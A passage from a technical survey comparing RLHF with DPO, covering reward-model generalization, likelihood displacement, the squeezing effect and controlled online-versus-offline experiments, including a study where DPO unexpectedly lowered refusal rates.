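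The accompanying experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a dataset of safety preferences, with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. To weaken the policy, the researchers froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. It lost when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. However, the "strong" reward model was the true scorer, which no developer has. The experiment therefore supports the second row of the table, but it doesn't show that a reward model learned from preference pairs would be good enough for a real training run to fall in that row.

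### Why a reward may need fewer labels than a policy

Even if both models could express what they need, one might be easier to learn. A reward model scores only finished responses, whereas the optimal policy must reflect, at each token, everything that could follow. Writing $y_{\le t}$ for the response up to token $t$, the same paper gives the optimum as

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right)$$

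with $q^*$ defined by a recursion that unrolls to

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The average covers every way the reference policy might complete the text. Suppose judges care only whether an answer about a museum includes its opening hours. A reward model has to detect opening hours, whereas the policy has to predict, after "The Louvre is", which next words make the reference policy likely to mention them. That prediction depends on how the reference policy tends to complete text as well as on what the judges prefer.

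The paper turns this into a theorem with a task that has two-token responses. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which only $k$ have nonzero weights. Such a reward is *sparse*, and a learner that penalizes nonzero weights can exploit that. The optimal policy for the first token must also include the expected value of the second, which in this construction spreads over all $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, and ignoring constants, the mean squared error of the reward differences is

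$$\text{reward model: at most}\ \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least}\ \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 2,000 pairs, the expressions give 0.19 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO. They are equal at $n=d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 14,500 pairs here. Beyond that point, the upper bound for the reward model exceeds the lower bound for DPO, so the theorem shows an advantage for the reward model only when data is scarce.

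The lower bound for DPO also assumes a learner that treats the first token's weights as an arbitrary unknown. In this task, a learner that knew the reference policy could calculate the expected value of the second token and subtract it, which would make the problem sparse again. But the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF does this same calculation, so if anything the exception supports the paper's explanation.

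The separation disappears if the policy can reweight whole responses directly, as in Kim and colleagues' setting. The reward and the policy then have the same weights and need the same number of samples. The advantage of a separate reward model therefore depends on the token-by-token form of the policy model, not on sampling.

On GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, an explicit reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer. This agrees with the theorem, though the experiment didn't establish that the judges' rewards were sparse.

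### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a more general explanation. In many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route requires choosing the right direction at every junction.

Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the two classes of functions are about equally large, and the standard argument that a simpler class needs fewer samples doesn't directly apply. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions when simple ones fit. If the judges' reward is simple, fitting a reward model leads to a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal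 for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They prove that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if it could be restricted to that smaller set, provided that the policy class can express the optimum for the fitted reward. On this account, sampling from the policy only serves to compute the best policy for a reward that is already known.

Rewards and policies are equivalent, but they aren't necessarily equally easy to learn. Computing a policy's implicit reward requires taking a logarithm, while finding the optimal policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

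To test the idea, they trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy, with one linear layer added, and was trained on the same human comparisons. For online training, they drew 25 summaries per post, scored them with this reward model and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The offline and online runs used the same optimizer, hyperparameters and number of updates. Online training produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

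Several other explanations did badly in follow-up tests:

- If extra samples merely made optimization easier, more of them should help. Adding prompts until the online dataset was nearly three times as large hardly changed the win rate.
- If reward models gained from the variety of the human dataset, a narrow dataset should remove the advantage. A round of online training still improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from the fine-tuned model.

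The researchers also tested whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. They had the policy write many summaries and used a reward model to select the best one. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This is consistent with InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a largest policy with 175 billion.

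Under this explanation, online training should not help where judging an output is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The second used ROUGE-L instead of judges. This metric counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the generated one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it out. Online training brought no gain on this task, although improvement was still possible, since a further pass of offline DPO brought a small gain.

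Both results have other possible causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and an explanation based on coverage predicts the same outcome. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, so it may have scored summaries inaccurately, and an inaccurate reward model would not help under any theory.

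A clear online advantage on a task where judging is demonstrably as hard as writing would count against the hypothesis. So would the lack of an advantage on long tasks with easy checks, since Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to grow with the planning a task requires. They also predict that the gap should disappear with unlimited pairs, because enough data would determine the policy directly. In their experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes, which they take to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. They may be right, but then a constant gap can't refute the theory until someone finds a task small enough for a dataset to determine the policy.

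### How well implicit rewards generalize

All these arguments suggest that an explicit reward model should judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

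The datasets differed in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also varied one thing at a time. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Llama 3 models. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. The second test is more relevant because the policy's own outputs change during training.

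Swamy and colleagues found that, even on held-out pairs from the training distribution, an explicit reward model was more accurate than an implicit reward trained without a reference policy, which was in turn more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries. They conclude that poor generalization outside that distribution can't be the root cause, since the gap already appears within it. The near-tie in Lin and colleagues' experiments suggests that the gap depends on the task or the amount of data. None of these accuracies measures the text that a policy generates, a distinction that Tang and colleagues examine in their own classification tests.

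*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) approaches the question through learning dynamics, or how an update on one response changes the scores of others. Suppose training changes only the last layer, and a judge prefers "visit the cathedral" to "visit the countryside". Updating the implicit reward changes the scores of "cathedral" and "countryside" but not that of "Notre-Dame", even though Notre-Dame is a cathedral. An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to its internal representation of the whole response. If it represents visiting Notre-Dame and visiting the cathedral similarly, the reward for visiting Notre-Dame also rises. The contrast is less sharp in full training because the lower layers change too.

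Lin and colleagues also ran a comparison that holds the sampling procedure fixed and varies only the form of the reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO and then continued for two rounds on newly sampled responses to new prompts. In one run an explicit reward model labelled the responses, and in the other the implicit reward from the first DPO stage did. Both rewards came from the same original comparisons. The table gives the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after correction for length:

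| Source of the labels | Before training | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Training on new samples improved offline DPO by 1.0 percentage point with implicit labels and 3.8 with explicit labels. In this experiment, most of the benefit of going online depended on scoring the samples with a separate reward model.

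## Measurements of where probability goes during training

In many offline DPO runs, the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. This is possible because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

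Some policies minimize the loss while giving the preferred responses little or no probability, but gradient descent won't necessarily find these policies. To see when it moves toward them, we have to look at what a single update does.

### Why shared parameters matter

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise it fastest. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO update on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the effect of a small step, which in terms of log-probabilities is

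$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)= c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)= c\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive number that shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. The preferred response loses probability when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be the longer one. The rejected response then loses even more.

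This cannot happen if every response has its own parameter, a score called a *logit*, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. An update on one pair raises the preferred response's logit by $c$, lowers the rejected one's by $c$ and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred response's log-probability changes by $c\,(1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$, which is never negative. The log-probability of every response outside the pair changes by the same amount, $c\,(\pi(y_l)-\pi(y_w))$, so these responses keep their proportions to one another.

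In the earlier Paris example, the reference policy gave Notre-Dame and the countryside 49% each and the page of repeated "Paris" 2%. Training a separate logit for each response until Notre-Dame is nine times as probable as the countryside changes these probabilities to 88.9%, 9.9% and 1.2%. The far policy, which repeats "Paris" 90% of the time, has the same loss, but training on this pair would never reach it from this reference policy. With several pairs for one prompt, a preferred response can still lose probability if it is the rejected response in another pair.

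Language models do share parameters. A model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its *unembedding*. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, so an update that moves the hidden state changes the logits of all tokens.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes", with unembeddings of 1, 1.5 and −1. Fixed constants added to the logits make the starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only $h$ can move. To prefer "No" to "Never", training has to increase $h-1.5h=-0.5h$, so it lowers $h$. The average unembedding, weighted by probability, is 0.95, and each log-probability changes in proportion to $-0.5$ times the token's distance from that average:

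- "No": $-0.5\times(1-0.95)=-0.025$
- "Never": $-0.5\times(1.5-0.95)=-0.275$
- "Yes": $-0.5\times(-1-0.95)=+0.975$

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but both lose probability to "Yes". The effect grows as training continues. The last column of the table shows separate logits trained to the same loss as the previous column, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Start | $h$ lowered by 1 | $h$ lowered by 2 | Separate logits |
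|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.600 | 0.394 | 0.097 | 0.778 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.143 |
| "Yes" (in no pair) | 0.100 | 0.486 | 0.885 | 0.079 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses. They treat the hidden state and the unembeddings as parameters that training can move freely. With $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ for the unembeddings of the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token $z$, the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to

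$$m-\big(1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big)\,W_w\!\cdot W_l-\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,W_z\!\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

where $m$ is never negative. The second term is a penalty for similarity between the two tokens. In the example, the three terms are 1.075, −1.05 and −0.05, which add up to −0.025.

If training also updates the unembeddings, $m$ includes another term, proportional to the squared length of the hidden state. In the example, this term is $0.7h^2$, so "No" would lose probability only if $h$ were within about 0.19 of zero. Displacement is therefore not inevitable even when the tokens are similar.

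A second theorem describes which tokens gain probability. Apart from a shift common to all other tokens, the log-probability of token $z$ changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$. If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, most of what their unembeddings share cancels in the difference, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning. In the example, the difference is −0.5, which has the same sign as the unembedding of "Yes".

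### Tests with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested this on three language models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say. They briefly trained each model on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair of tokens.

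| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
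| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "sure" |

The drops range from 0.21 to 0.96. In the paper's terminology, displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Displacement towards the variants is benign because they are the same word in lower case or with a space in front. The largest drop in the table is benign, but one of the two smallest is catastrophic, since it moved probability from "No" to "yes".

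Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, responses with many tokens or the fine-tuning stage. These runs trained on a single example with one-token responses, and the result was similar without the fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. None of those factors is necessary, though some may make displacement worse. Unstable training isn't the cause either, because Razin and colleagues left out runs in which the loss rose at any step. The figures are the largest falls in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, so the probability may have recovered somewhat by the end.

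### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states at every position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\!\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a single update, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The exact theorem multiplies each inner product between two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because more than 69% of them were positive on average in their models and datasets.

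To test the score, they ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another public dataset. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model with DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, a subset with a higher score always showed more displacement, for every model. The preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the lowest-scoring one. Results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted displacement.

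The score partly measures length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If $H_l$ is twice $H_w$, the score is $\|H_w\|^2$, and if $H_l$ is half of $H_w$, the score is $-\tfrac12\|H_w\|^2$. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. The test did not compare the score with the difference in length, which might also have predicted displacement fairly well.

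Pairs for other prompts can add to the effect even if they don't contradict the pair in question. Suppose the preferred answer to one prompt is "No", and a pair for another prompt has "Sure" as the preferred answer and "Maybe" as the rejected one. If the model gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, training on the second pair usually lowers the probability of "No" on that prompt. This happens because the hidden states of different prompts are similar, so an update for one prompt carries over to others.

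### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement did clear damage in one experiment from the same paper. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and had a second model classify each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

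| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Training had no other goal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

Because the models often refused, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The models were therefore mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". As the loss improved, the preferred refusals lost probability, and the models began to comply with requests that they had refused in both responses before training.

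The model being trained had written all the responses in these pairs, so they were on-policy at the start of training. Sampling pairs from the model itself therefore doesn't protect against harmful displacement. Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" pairs, in which a range of other models had written the responses and people had labelled them. With those off-policy pairs, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop. Each gold pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal, and this greater contrast probably explains the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that off-policy responses are safer.

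Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset did. So did training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. The second result is harder to explain, because if displacement simply moved probability to the opposite of the preferred response, training a model to prefer one harmful answer to another should have made it refuse more often.

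Filtering the data by CHES score prevented the damage. Razin and colleagues divided the score's terms by response length, to avoid favouring long responses, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate more effectively than training on all the pairs with an extra loss term to support the preferred responses.

Judging by the size of the dataset, the subset contained fewer than 20 pairs. A smaller dataset means fewer updates, which would limit any drop in refusals but can't explain an increase. The low-scoring pairs were mostly those with one refusal and one non-refusal, so in this case a developer could have chosen similar pairs from the labels alone. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall, as they had with the full dataset.

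### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes. They start from the half of the DPO update that pushes the rejected response down. In a softmax with separate logits, pushing down $y_l$ changes the log-probability of every other response $y$ by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)=c\,\Big(\pi(y)+\pi(y_l)-\sum_{k}\pi(k)^2\Big)$$

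The sum over all responses $k$ is large if the distribution is concentrated on a few of them. If $y_l$ is already improbable, most responses then have a negative total and lose probability, while the most probable one gains it. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. The table gives the changes for $c=1$ in two cases.

| | Probability | Change in log-probability | Probability | Change in log-probability |
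|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable response | 0.80 | +0.151 | 0.50 | +0.465 |
| Second response | 0.12 | −0.529 | 0.10 | +0.065 |
| Third response | 0.07 | −0.579 | 0.05 | +0.015 |
| Rejected response | 0.01 | −1.639 | 0.35 | −0.685 |

In the left-hand case, the second and third responses lose a lot of probability even though the update did not target them. In the right-hand case, the rejected response is probable enough that all the others gain probability. Ren and Sutherland conclude that off-policy data are risky because another model's rejected responses often have very low probability under the policy. On-policy rejected responses tend to be more probable, which may be one reason on-policy DPO often does better.

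They tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the two responses in the pair, paraphrases of them, answers to other prompts and random sentences. All of these lost probability during DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response they paraphrased, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. The training signal therefore reached the paraphrases, but the general decline outweighed it.

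At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The total did rise, from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This shows that the model put much more probability on its top next token, but it doesn't identify a full response that became more likely. The top tokens may not form a sensible text when put together, and they can change during training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of increase could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

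They also tested the mechanism by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%.

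### Two predictions compared

The two accounts differ on which pairs are dangerous and where the probability goes. According to Ren and Sutherland, the danger is greatest when the rejected response is improbable, and the probability goes to whatever was already likely under the model. Razin and colleagues attribute the danger to similarity between the two responses. In their analysis, the difference between the responses' representations determines which answers gain probability, and these can include answers that were previously unlikely.

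The one-word tests favour Razin and colleagues' explanation. In every row of the table above, the preferred token was already the most probable answer before DPO, so squeezing should have raised its probability further, but the probability fell. The refusal experiment is also hard to explain by squeezing, since the model had sampled the rejected responses itself.

Razin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden state, the upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels the squeezing, so the preferred token never loses probability. But this cancellation requires the upward push and the downward push on the rejected token to act on the same prediction. Once two longer responses diverge, the model predicts each next token from a different text, so nothing directly offsets the downward push on the later tokens of the rejected response.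 Squeezing could therefore contribute to displacement in long responses even though it fails to explain the one-word tests. Ren and Sutherland expect the effect to be more complicated in full DPO than in their basic analysis.

Jian and colleagues support the squeezing explanation. They state a theorem that if the preferred response loses probability in an update, the probability flows mainly to the most probable response. The theorem can't hold for all models. A counterexample adds a fourth answer, "Nope", with an unembedding of 1.2, to the earlier example, and gives "No", "Never", "Nope" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Preferring "No" to "Never" then changes their log-probabilities in proportion to −0.01, −0.26, −0.11 and +0.99, respectively. The preferred answer, "No", and the most probable answer, "Nope", both lose probability, while the least probable answer, "Yes",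 gains it.

Their experiment shows a milder problem, in which DPO can strengthen an existing error that the preference pairs leave out. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The preferred set contained the five most probable correct answers, and the rejected set contained five incorrect ones. The model's single most probable answer was also incorrect, and they left it out of both sets. During DPO, the preferred answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, but the most probable answer gained probability too. This is not likelihood displacement, because the preferred answers did not lose probability.

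In a separate run with the same model, the preferred responses slowly gained probability and then lost it. The quantity $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$ changed from positive to negative, as the one-step formula requires. A brief test early in training could therefore miss displacement that appears later.

Several later papers build on the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) equates it with likelihood displacement and traces it to the downward push on rejected responses, which makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Given the one-word tests, it seems better to use "displacement" for the observed fall in preferred responses' probability and "squeezing" for one possible cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images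 and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that contribute little to the loss but still produce large, noisy updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. Tang and colleagues found that preferred responses also lose probability in online training, so sampling new responses does not remove displacement.

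### Total probability on the dataset's responses

*Rethinking DPO* measures the sum of the probabilities of the two responses in each preference pair. The logarithm of this sum declined steadily during DPO training of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The paper concludes that probability moved to responses outside the dataset.

When the two labelled responses lose probability, unseen responses gain it, but the amount is negligible. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the average log-probability of a preferred response was about −90 even after fine-tuning on it, which is a probability of around $10^{-39}$. For responses of that length, practically all of the probability is on unseen responses both before and after DPO. The important change is how training redistributes probability among those unseen responses, which the sum for the two labelled ones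 doesn't directly measure.

The researchers reason that similar responses probably lose probability too, and Ren and Sutherland's results for paraphrases support this. But those paraphrases, written by another model, are only a few of an enormous number of possible responses. The refusal rate is more informative because it measures the total probability of all refusals. When it falls from 74.4% to 33.4%, 41% of the model's probability has moved from refusals to other responses.

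Very small problems avoid this difficulty because the labelled responses have a substantial share of the probability. *Rethinking DPO* includes a problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each. DPO gave unseen responses too much probability on some prompts, much as in Xu and colleagues' synthetic test. Such results don't indicate how often this happens in large models.

### When both responses should lose probability

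Song and colleagues argue that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses sometimes have to fall for the policy to improve. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a better policy has to give most of its probability to responses outside it. DPO can shift probability this way when responses share features, as in the earlier example where the reward depended only on practical detail.

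Their example has three responses, each with two features: (1, 0) for the first, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the true reward is 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst one.) Comparisons of the first two responses show that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second is worth 4.5. The third response is another half unit along, so under a policy that is linear in these features, its implied reward is another 4.5 higher. With $\beta=1$, DPO's optimum gives the third response 98.9% of the time and the second, which judges preferred in the data, 1.1%.

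This is displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, and it is also the best possible outcome. As in the example with "No" and "Never", an update on two responses affects a third because all three depend on the same parameters. The result is good here because the update that favors the preferred response over the rejected one also raises the probability of an even better response. In the other example, favoring "No" over "Never" raises the probability of "Yes".

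Some decline is unavoidable even if the dataset already includes the best response. Suppose both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and the dataset is very large. The average change in log-probability over all these responses, preferred and rejected together, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

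which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. The preferred responses can gain on average only if the rejected ones lose more than they gain.

In the first Paris example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 2. If the pairs come from the reference policy and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, then at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective the preferred responses lose 0.04 in average log-probability and the rejected ones lose 0.45. The average reward rises from 0.9 to 1.38. A test that counts any drop in the preferred responses' average log-probability as displacement would wrongly flag this optimum.

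### Telling harmless displacement from harmful

Whether displacement does harm depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability. If training moves a share $M$ of the probability, the average reward changes by $M$ times the difference in average reward between the responses that gain probability and those that lose it. The training loss, the margin between the two responses and the probability of the preferred response don't measure this difference. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B, so plots of the two would look much alike. But Llama-3-8B still agreed with the statement, while OLMo-1B often gave the opposite answer.

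The most direct way to measure where probability goes is to sample responses to the same prompts before and after training and have a judge compare them. This requires new labels because most of the responses that gain probability are not in the dataset. If responses fall into clear categories, such as refusals and non-refusals or correct and incorrect answers, counting the responses in each category is enough. Some prompts should come from outside the training set, and the measurements should be repeated throughout training because displacement can begin late.

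The task also affects the risk. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct solution will most likely go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier reports that DPO harmed mathematical reasoning. Everyday requests have many acceptable answers, and DPO has improved many models on them, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common, but their refusal experiment shows that it can occur even when many answers are acceptable, since a model can refuse a request in many ways.

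## Controlled comparisons of online and offline training

Comparisons of PPO with offline DPO usually vary the loss, the source of the responses, the compute and the tuning effort all at once. Tang and colleagues varied only the source of the responses. They trained every policy with the IPO loss, which works on any labelled pair, and took the pairs either from a fixed dataset or from the current policy at each update.

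### The same loss with two sources of pairs

The experiments used four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. For each dataset, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. They treated this "golden" model's preferences as the ground truth and used it to relabel every pair.

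The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to fit a preference model of the same size as the policy, which then labelled the pairs that the policy sampled. Online training therefore had no information about the golden judge beyond what the dataset contained.

The researchers measured quality as the win rate against a fixed strong policy, with the golden model as judge, and plotted it against the trained policy's reverse KL from the starting model. A higher learning rate, a weaker penalty and longer training all move a policy further from its start, so comparing runs after equal numbers of updates could favour whichever run happened to move the right distance.

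In both online and offline runs, quality rose with KL and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization. At the same KL, the online policies generally did better, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain the lead, because the offline curves pool results from three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting. Earlier work had, however, tuned that setting on the summarization task. The runs also differed in compute, since online training had to generate text and fit a preference model.

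### Replaying the online data in a different order

Tang and colleagues saved the roughly 128,000 labelled pairs from an online run of 4,000 updates and trained offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware. They then trained again on the same prompts, responses and labels in shuffled order. Overall, the shuffled run did little better than training on the original dataset and stayed well below the online run. The likely exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online run.

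This result counts against the simplest coverage explanation, that online training wins because its data contain better responses. If the last fifth of the online data covers some policy with a constant of $C$, the whole dataset, shuffled or not, covers that policy with a constant of at most $5C$, because a fifth of its pairs come from that part. Offline training doesn't learn to produce the good responses even though its dataset contains them.

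Coverage could still explain the gap in a subtler way. Song and colleagues' theorem for DPO requires the data to cover every policy that training might return, and 128,000 pairs can't do that. If an offline run drifts towards a bad response that appears in no pair, nothing in the data corrects it. An online run would soon sample that response and compare it with another. Its data always cover the current policy, a property that shuffling removes.

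The order of the pairs doesn't have to be exact. Light shuffling barely changed performance, which dropped only after the pairs had moved far from their original places.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss called Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still beat training on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched the online run, at least over the range of KL the runs reached. Coverage therefore seems to explain most of online training's advantage when the loss doesn't push down rejected responses.

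Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect would explain both results. In shuffled data, the first update can use a pair from the end of the online run, when the policy is still very unlikely to produce either response. IPO lowers the probability of such unlikely responses further, which causes squeezing, while Best-of-2 does not. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two losses also differ in other ways, such as IPO's fixed margin.

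### Strong responses, accurate rankings and larger models

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training suffers because its datasets contain mediocre responses. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting one.

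They describe this as a case that the theory of IPO fails to predict, since its optimum should improve on the policy that wrote the data. The guarantee is weaker than that, however. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the pairs. IPO's optimum maximizes the win rate against $\mu$ minus $\beta$ times the KL from the *starting* policy. Because $\mu$ is itself a candidate and beats itself half the time, the optimum must satisfy

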